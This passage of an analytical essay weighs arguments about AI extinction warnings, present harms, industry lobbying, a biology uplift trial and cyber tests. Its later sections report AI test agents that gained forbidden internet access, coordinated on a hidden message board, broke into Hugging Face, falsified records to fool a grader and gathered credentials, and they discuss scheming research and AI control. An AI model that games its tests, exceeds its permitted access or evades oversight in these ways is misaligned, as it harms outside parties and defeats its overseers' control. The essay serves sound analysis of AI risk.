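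| Impact if they happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. It counts against the distraction argument, because people who read about extinction became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause present harms too.

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the argument. It narrowly misses the threshold and is larger than any of the rises, but it is only about a twentieth of the scale. It did not reappear when the researchers asked a larger sample the same question. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect on perceived impact is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the headlines may have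 affected people in the two countries differently.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because extinction would be far worse than biased decisions. The similar ratings suggest that some participants answered the impact question based on how real each danger seemed to them.

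The experiments measured opinions after a single reading of five headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of such headlines. People's views may also have changed since 2024. In addition, the experiments gave participants something extra to read without taking anything away. An editor who puts extinction on the front page may leave out a story about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never hear of the arrest cannot worry about it. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but a donor or a legislator eventually has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a weaker claim than the one in her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

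Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a case for putting existing harms first in 2023, publicly responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He did not think the argument had held up for policy either, because AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

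### Money and researchers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the Zurich experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that work on present harms has not lost support, citing 2023 data on Google searches and grants. That spring, the pause letter and the extinction statement brought existential risk into the news. During and after that period, searches for prominent critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and for organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, were at least about as common as before. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

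A statistical model of the search data was meant to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. But people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the model's results depend on the assumption that no other outside event, such as a congressional hearing on AI, affected both sets of searches. The researcher who compiled the data considered each piece of evidence weak on its own, and described their own work in AI governance as closer to the side worried about existential risk.

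The grants are more direct evidence. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics, made large grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and another campaign group, AI for the People. On 1 November that year ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have preceded the publicity about extinction.

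Funding has since grown on both sides. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. That October ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme concerned with AI's effects on areas such as work, education and democracy. Major donors were therefore still supporting work on AI's social effects after two years of extinction warnings. The two sums cover different periods and purposes, so comparing them does not establish which side is better funded.

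Even if funding for work on present harms is growing, it could have grown faster without competition from AI safety, so it matters where the safety money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy's other large causes include global health, pandemics and farm animals. If its staff stopped worrying about AI takeover, they would probably spend more on those causes than on audits of hiring software. One kind of AI work is more likely to displace another in a government department with a fixed budget for AI.

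The clearest example of present harms being displaced comes from Britain. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and would not focus on bias. One of the world's best-funded public teams of AI experts therefore dropped bias from its agenda. But the decision also reflected a political turn towards security and economic growth, and the dangers the government emphasised were mostly crime and attacks by hostile states rather than AI takeover. Britain's equality and data protection regulators still deal with discrimination.

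Cuts elsewhere can also be explained without extinction warnings. Microsoft disbanded an ethics team in March 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team that November, and OpenAI dissolved its team studying how to control superintelligence in May 2024. If concern about extinction had been taking resources from ethics work inside these companies, OpenAI's team should have prospered. Competition to release products is a simpler explanation for all three cuts. In April 2025, after Trump returned to office, the National Science Foundation, an American government agency, cancelled many grants for research on diversity and misinformation. The change of administration is enough to explain those cancellations.

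Much less is known about researchers' choices. Roytburg and Miller showed that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but this does not show that either field takes people from the other. A better test would be to follow young computer scientists over time and ask those who entered AI safety what they would have done instead. If many had planned to work on fairness or privacy, the distraction argument would be much stronger.

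### What would show that warnings shifted legislation

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the Prospect essay that if people build regulation around a "future fantasy", they will give up on the hard work of governing the technology they already have.

The most convincing evidence that extinction warnings displace action on present harms would be a bill on present harms that failed because legislators gave its committee time, staff or votes to a bill on extinction. Sponsors might also drop a clause on discrimination to win support for one on catastrophic risk. To look for a wider effect, a researcher could compare states that debated frontier-model bills with similar states that did not, and check whether the first group then passed fewer laws on deepfakes or automated decisions. Counting bills alone would not be enough, because AI bills of every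 kind have multiplied since 2023.

The early evidence mostly goes against the claim that extinction warnings displace attention to present harms. In October 2023, when alarm about extinction was high, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that month that talk of hypothetical harms diverted resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Trump revoked it in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of risk.

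The Bletchley Park summit fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four discussions of risk related to catastrophe or loss of control, and the fourth was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international work and national laws were better suited to present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if the other work is being done, though a summit of world leaders draws more attention than a national regulator.

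In California in 2024, concern about other harms helped stop a law on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill on the largest models, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive.

Swoboda and colleagues also test the reasoning behind the distraction argument. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

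- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they call for self-regulation.
- It allows companies to turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument also depends on the premise that these effects distract people from present harms. The paper finds little support for any part of the argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the popularity of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed superintelligence, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks.

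This criticism is fair, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the critics. A lack of evidence that warnings attracted investors does not show that they attracted none. The paper concedes that priorities may conflict somewhat. For example, removing biased material from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Some of the best-known warnings have come from AI companies themselves. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model because it was supposedly too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and nothing happened except that people became more curious about the company. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted companies because it could find flaws in software, and announced the decision with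 a slick video. The article adds that people often find an argument more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses, according to research going back to the 1940s. A company that talks about its product's dangers may therefore seem more trustworthy when it talks about the product's power.

Companies can also make a model sound more independent than it was. OpenAI's published account of GPT-4 described a test in which the model deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine (2026) points out that this account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. OpenAI had volunteered the account, and the magazine suggests that such stories are the best advertising "money can't buy".

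Investors are the audience most likely to respond to extinction warnings. *KI als Gefahr oder "Doom Trolling"?*, Janzen's report for the German broadcaster ZDF, quotes Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as saying that investors like the impression of a technology resembling a force of nature. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors who believe a company may soon own the most powerful tool ever built will care less about what it earns today.

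The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a New York Times guest essay published in June 2026, that the warnings are indefensible whether or not the companies believe them. If they think their products might wipe out humanity, he argues, they should stop developing them at once and lobby to make their competitors stop too. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich their shareholders. Newport suggests that they may want to make their technology look powerful before a share sale or to attract engineers who share these fears. He also cites the investor David Sacks, an adviser on AI, who accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests, for instance by making compliance too expensive for small competitors.

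But continuing to build AI does not prove that a company disbelieves its own warnings. It might believe the danger is real and carry on because it trusts nobody else to be careful, as Coxon said of people at Anthropic. Newport rejects this reasoning, saying that one company's recklessness does not give another the right to do the same. It may be a convenient excuse, but a company can still sincerely believe it. A reader of Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a summary on his website, said that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s similarly knew their business was dangerous and carried on because it was profitable.

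But the fossil fuel companies hid what they knew. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the AI industry also differs from tobacco companies, because it overwhelms the debate with possible future risks instead of casting doubt on evidence of harm. A company could use both methods, warning the public about superintelligence while demanding that legislators provide more proof of present harms.

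### What the warnings cost the companies

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, replied in September 2026 that the warnings were bad marketing. It argued that they had given politicians a reason to call for hearings and pauses when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations, and that they could hurt the planned share sales. The newsletter gave no evidence that investors had lost interest.

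Newport's own essay contains better evidence that Anthropic's warnings hurt the company. Two months after Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous for general release, it released one version with safeguards and gave a small group another version with some of those safeguards removed. The Trump administration put the models on an export-control list, citing national security, which forced Anthropic to suspend access for a time. Newport interprets this partly as the government calling Anthropic's bluff. If so, Anthropic lost customers because of how it had described the danger.

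The warnings may also have damaged the companies' reputations. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* cites a March NBC poll in which 57 per cent of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and suggests that the executives' gloomy messages are one reason. But a warning that puts off the public could still attract investors or businesses. Sam Altman called Anthropic's handling of Mythos "fear-based marketing" but restricted OpenAI's own new security tool soon afterwards, possibly because he had decided that the danger was real or that the marketing worked.

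Companies also keep quiet about some dangers. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used library of software code. OpenAI confirmed this only after it was reported, and insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Earlier, in July 2024, whistleblowers accused the company of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, as Swoboda and colleagues note. OpenAI would have had little reason to play these stories down if alarming stories always helped to sell AI. Companies seem more willing to publicise a danger when it suggests that their product is powerful than when it suggests that they were careless.

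Critics have also said that the executives never acted on their fears. Fortune (2024) complained that none of the technology leaders who signed the extinction statement appeared to have slowed down. That is no longer true of OpenAI, which withheld its latest model. In *AI #188*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes that decision to alignment failures. The decision is some evidence of sincerity, but ordinary commercial caution might have led to it too, since customers would not want a model that ignored their instructions.

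Many who warn about extinction do not sell AI. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and members of civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio built their careers at universities. Coxon had given up his unvested shares, although Big Technology notes that whistleblowers can gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups.

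A warning can be true even if the company giving it profits from it, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies benefit from fear of it. But motives affect how much weight a person's word deserves, so an executive's estimate of the chance of extinction should count for little on its own. So should reassurance from a company that wants to avoid regulation, as Meta did when Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun dismissed the danger. Logs of what an AI system did, or tests by people with no stake in the result, are better evidence than either.

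### Whose expertise gets heard

In Prospect, Emily Bender laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", a complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. She objects that journalists treat people who build AI, whether hopeful or afraid, as authorities on what it will do to society, and class everyone else as sceptics. According to the essay, optimists and pessimists inside the industry both proclaim the technology's awesome power. Marx, a Canadian technology critic, similarly wrote in September that the industry was not necessarily the most trustworthy source on where its technology was heading.

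Bender is right that knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on labour markets, policing or war. But people who work in the laboratories have information that outsiders lack, especially about unreleased models. A linguist or a sociologist could assess whether a chatbot misleads its users, but would need access to an unreleased model to judge whether it had tried to evade its developers' controls. Journalists often ask engineers about both the models' behaviour and their effects on society, although these questions require different knowledge.

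Bender has described the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Some of the claims now have better support than when she began making this criticism, though others still rest on guesses about systems nobody has built. Researchers could measure whether the press gives too much space to people in the industry by counting whom reporters quote about AI and on what subjects. If reporters quoted mostly engineers in articles about policing and employment, as well as in those about model design, her point would be much stronger.

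### What the companies lobbied for

A practical test of sincerity, suggested by Newport's argument, is whether companies that warn of disaster lobby for laws that would restrain them. If the capture theory is right, they will lobby for laws that restrain their competitors more than themselves.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States should create an agency to license the most powerful models. The proposal seemed to serve both safety and OpenAI's interests, since licensing could have made AI safer and kept new companies out of the market. But *Time* reported that June that OpenAI had quietly lobbied the European Union in 2022 to avoid having its general-purpose models classed as high-risk. In May 2025, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model could be released.

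The table shows the positions the four companies took on four important measures. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on large models, and a year later signed SB 53, a more modest transparency law. The European code of practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with EU law.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
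| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker terms, then gave cautious support | Opposed it | Opposed it |
| Proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Had already asked for relief from state laws | Opposed it | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |
| European code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed, with reservations | Refused to sign |
| SB 53 (2025) | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |

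The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had pressed the Senate to pass the ban on state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The simplest version of the capture theory does not fit this record well. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies far more than start-ups. A large company that wanted to hold back small competitors would have had little reason to support it, and three of the four opposed it. Meta, which had done most to play down the risk of extinction, was the most consistent opponent of regulation. Meta gave its models away, so it had reason to fear liability for later misuse, but OpenAI and Google kept theirs private and still opposed the bill.

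Anthropic's record comes closest to meeting Newport's test, though the laws it has supported were fairly mild. On SB 1047, it asked California to drop penalties for inadequate precautions in cases where no harm had yet occurred. After the state weakened the bill, Dario Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. SB 53 mostly required large developers to disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents, much of which Anthropic already did voluntarily. Supporting it therefore required little change from Anthropic, and would have made sense whether the company was sincere or wanted its competitors to face the same requirements.

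The AI industry is more sharply divided in its political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI rules. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

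The two companies that warn most about AI also disagreed over whether developers should be liable for a catastrophe. According to *Wired*, in April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or enormous financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. A company that took such disasters seriously might still want protection from bankruptcy, but the bill would have removed one of the main reasons to be careful.

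OpenAI's words and its allies' actions have also diverged. In early June 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #171* called the company's new policy proposals remarkably good but condemned the conduct of political groups he considers OpenAI's own. Janzen reports that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for stronger government regulation.

The record of OpenAI, Google and Meta up to early 2026 looks most like the ordinary behaviour of large companies. They accepted regulation in principle, opposed most of the specific duties that would have burdened them, and preferred one set of national rules to many state ones. This is regulatory capture in the broad sense of trying to shape rules to suit the industry, but it did not depend on raising fears about AI, since Meta lobbied in much the same way while calling those fears exaggerated.

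Anthropic's position became less clear in October 2026, when someone leaked a bill that the company had been privately promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #191*, describes the bill as similar to an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. He found Amodei's eventual explanation better than the company's first attempts, but it still troubled him. Mowshowitz takes extinction risk very seriously and holds the companies to a strict standard. Anthropic may have thought a weaker bill was more likely to pass. But publicly calling for the industry to slow down while privately asking legislators for less than they have already proposed invites suspicion.

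## What tests and incidents show about current danger

By late 2026 there were enough incident records and independent tests of AI systems to check the sceptics' view that current AI is far from able to cause a catastrophe. That view holds up fairly well for biology, at least for 2025 models, and much less well for cyber attacks. Whether it holds up for loss of control depends largely on what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

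### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many people fear that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The risk depends on how much *uplift* the chatbot gives, which is how much better people perform a dangerous task with AI than with the tools they had before. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind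 and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group had any laboratory training except in safety, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

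Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results suggest that AI helped a little. Sixty-nine per cent of the AI group grew cells, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached each intermediate step the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. In a statistical model combining all the tasks, AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers turned to this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

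The trial supports the sceptics' point that test scores can exaggerate how useful a model is. Models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading instructions.

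But the researchers warn that the trial provides little evidence about the worst case. A trained biologist could spot a wrong answer that misled a novice, and so might gain more from AI. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones are far more capable. However, the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

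The companies' own statements sound more alarming. The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with safeguards as a precaution, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution. In an earlier, smaller trial run by Anthropic, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

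These findings are compatible, because a person can write a much better plan and still be unable to carry it out. The companies also claimed only that they could not rule out their models enabling an attack. The trial doesn't rule it out either, but it suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier in 2025, which strengthens the case for controls on laboratories and biological materials.

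### Simulated networks and real attacks

Practical skill is much less of a barrier in hacking, because an AI agent can carry out the attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests this on simulated company networks, where an agent has to break in and take control through a long series of steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours.

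A success rate of three in ten is unreliable, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 97 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, since a failed one might alert the victim. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

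The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence on that point, because the agents attacked a working company. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of its software code. The report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Few criminals could afford the resources involved, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and those that did most of the damage used exceptionally large amounts of computing power.

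Much less is certain about the "Black October" hacks of 2026, since the alarmed posts about them did not say how many attackers had used AI. A rise in attacks might be due to better AI tools, newly discovered flaws or more active criminal groups. To show that AI was responsible, investigators would have to identify attacks that the same people could not have carried out as quickly or cheaply without it.

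Even so, two prominent sceptics now treat cyber attacks as urgent. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say it is plausible that AI will soon give attackers an advantage over defenders. They are not certain, but they think there is enough evidence to act now.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

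The trouble had started two months earlier. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account the company published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving messages for one another during training | Nothing |
| 26 May | Gained internet access they were not supposed to have | A team noticed around this time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp its significance |
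| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a test | Staff traced the alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Put an internal service out of action | Took the service offline, blocked some routes and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Rebuilt their message board, regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Received an alert, stopped the test and linked the activity to Hugging Face |

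Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

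The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

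METR found that the agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Yet of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90 per cent joined in. One agent objected in its reasoning to harming a real company until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part. These findings contradict an earlier claim by Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

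METR's investigation was independent but limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could study and could redact information that was not already public. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read, and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges considering how its report might affect companies' willingness to invite outsiders again.

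### A failure of security or of alignment

One reading is that OpenAI failed to take ordinary precautions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The clearest example is the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. An ordinary company that found an intruder using its systems in this way would probably have shut off access.

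Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur who dismisses the extinction risk, takes this reading furthest. In his interview with Mounk, he blames "incompetence and negligence" and accuses those responsible of diverting attention from a badly designed test. He says disabling the safety controls was like cutting a car's brake line to see what would happen. He also calls it ridiculous to talk of the agents collaborating, and points out that they were one program running many times in parallel.

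Kaplan is right that phrases such as "a thousand rogue AIs" make the agents sound like recruits to an army. But copies of one program can share what they find, and METR concluded that the group reached goals a single agent probably could not have. Kaplan also says it is "completely false" that the agents broke out, but OpenAI reported that they got past its controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The disabled safeguards explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they attacked a company unrelated to their task.

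That is the main argument for the second reading, which treats the incident as a failure of alignment. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". The company found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of its systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then rewarded this behaviour. It had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. If this reading is right, better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but left the model's tendency to probe in place. People who favour this reading also expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

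OpenAI's later tests support both readings. When it gave the model the instructions and software that customers normally use, attempts to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These results suggest known precautions work well, although OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. A company running millions of agents would still see some attacks even after a hundredfold reduction.

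### Kapoor and Narayanan's revision

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the incident. But they do not think companies can simply apply thirty-year-old security practices to AI agents. They say that securing AI agents, which they call *AI control*, is an unsolved problem that will need continued investment as agents improve.

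They would spend additional money on control before alignment, because a company can limit what an agent can do even if it cannot be sure what the agent will try to do. They also want AI companies to be liable for their agents' actions and to meet standards for how they are run. The last proposal fits the evidence well, because OpenAI had the June alert in time but its staff lacked clear rules about when to stop a test.

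Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies. They now say they made several mistakes:

- They paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, before the public uses it.
- They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.
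- They underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

The first mistake does the most damage to their earlier argument for calm, because that argument relied on people adopting AI slowly, and no customer had adopted the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify specific risks, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. This is practical, but their first mistake shows that such a list can miss something. In 2025 they worried about misuse of AI, but their framework did not prepare them for an attack that started inside a laboratory's own tests.

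They say events have supported their *continuity hypothesis*, which holds that AI's dangerous behaviour develops gradually, so that people see it before it does serious harm. Their evidence is that the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They add that the public reacted fiercely even though the harm was fairly small.

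The incident fits the hypothesis, but it is a weak test of it. People can count only the incidents they discover, and these will tend to be the ones in which agents hid their traces badly. Kapoor and Narayanan mention that many other cases came to light in the two weeks before they published their essay, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate. Some of that behaviour had therefore gone unnoticed for a while, at least by the public. The hypothesis would be better supported if companies searched their past records systematically and found nothing worse than they already knew about.

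### Whether the agents were scheming

Researchers define *scheming* as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. Several papers published before the incident claimed that models could already do this. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence for those claims was poor. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so they take AI's dangers seriously.

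Some critics compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace documented his own chimpanzee's signing in detail and found that its trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes, and they badly wanted the apes to succeed.

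Summerfield and colleagues find four similar weaknesses in the work on scheming. Much of it relies on anecdotes, such as one in which GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker after a researcher had suggested using the site. Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, a model answered dangerous questions wrongly after researchers told it to. The researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result may only show that models follow instructions.

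The third weakness is the lack of a clear theory of what counts as scheming. Experimenters often give a model two conflicting goals inside an alarming story, for example by telling it to finish its work at all costs and also to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict in a harmless setting. Nobody would call a model a threat to humanity for wavering between two desserts after it was told to recommend one but also informed that the other was better.

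Finally, they object to language that attributes human motives to models. One paper, for example, contains forms of the word "pretending" 137 times. They compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage is little evidence of how he behaves at home. They don't rule out scheming, and they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

The Hugging Face incident avoids some of these problems. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into attacking another company, and the agents did real damage. METR also counted how often behaviours occurred. The test allowed a rough comparison, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so apparently hopeless tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause.

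The incident is strong evidence that agents will break rules on a large scale, but weak evidence that they will conspire against the people in charge of them. The setting was unusual, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All those that METR found were small trials meant to fool the scoring program, though such records could also mislead people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

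Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tests to obtain information for the rest. This fits the philosopher David Thorstad's middle claim, that intelligent agents are likely to seek some power. It is not evidence for the much stronger claim that they would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The agents were pursuing better scores, and there is no report that they resisted when OpenAI shut them down.

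### Which sceptical claims survive

The most important sceptical claim is that current systems could not cause human extinction or take permanent control from people, and nothing in these tests or incidents suggests otherwise. The biology trial also supports the narrower claim that high test scores can be misleading, though it does not rule out that newer models or more skilled users would do much better.

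The claim that AI agents are too unreliable for long operations needs more qualification. The agents at OpenAI kept an attack going for days, divided up the work and recovered from setbacks, though they also got in one another's way and misunderstood the test they were trying to cheat. An operation that muddled could still do great harm if it targeted a hospital or a power grid.

Sceptics who assumed that companies would keep dangerous systems isolated, or would quickly notice an escape, were wrong in this case. OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of understanding what was happening, but it was weak at noticing the problem and deciding to act. The incident therefore offers only a little reassurance to those who think people can always switch an AI system off.

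That distinction matters for *q*, the chance in the worked example of precaution that a clear warning arrives in time to act. Encouragingly, the dangerous behaviour appeared about two months before the break-in, but several people at OpenAI saw part of it and none of them stopped it. A warning does not count towards *q* if it reaches the wrong team or nobody understands it. The public and legislators learned of the problem only after it had harmed another company.

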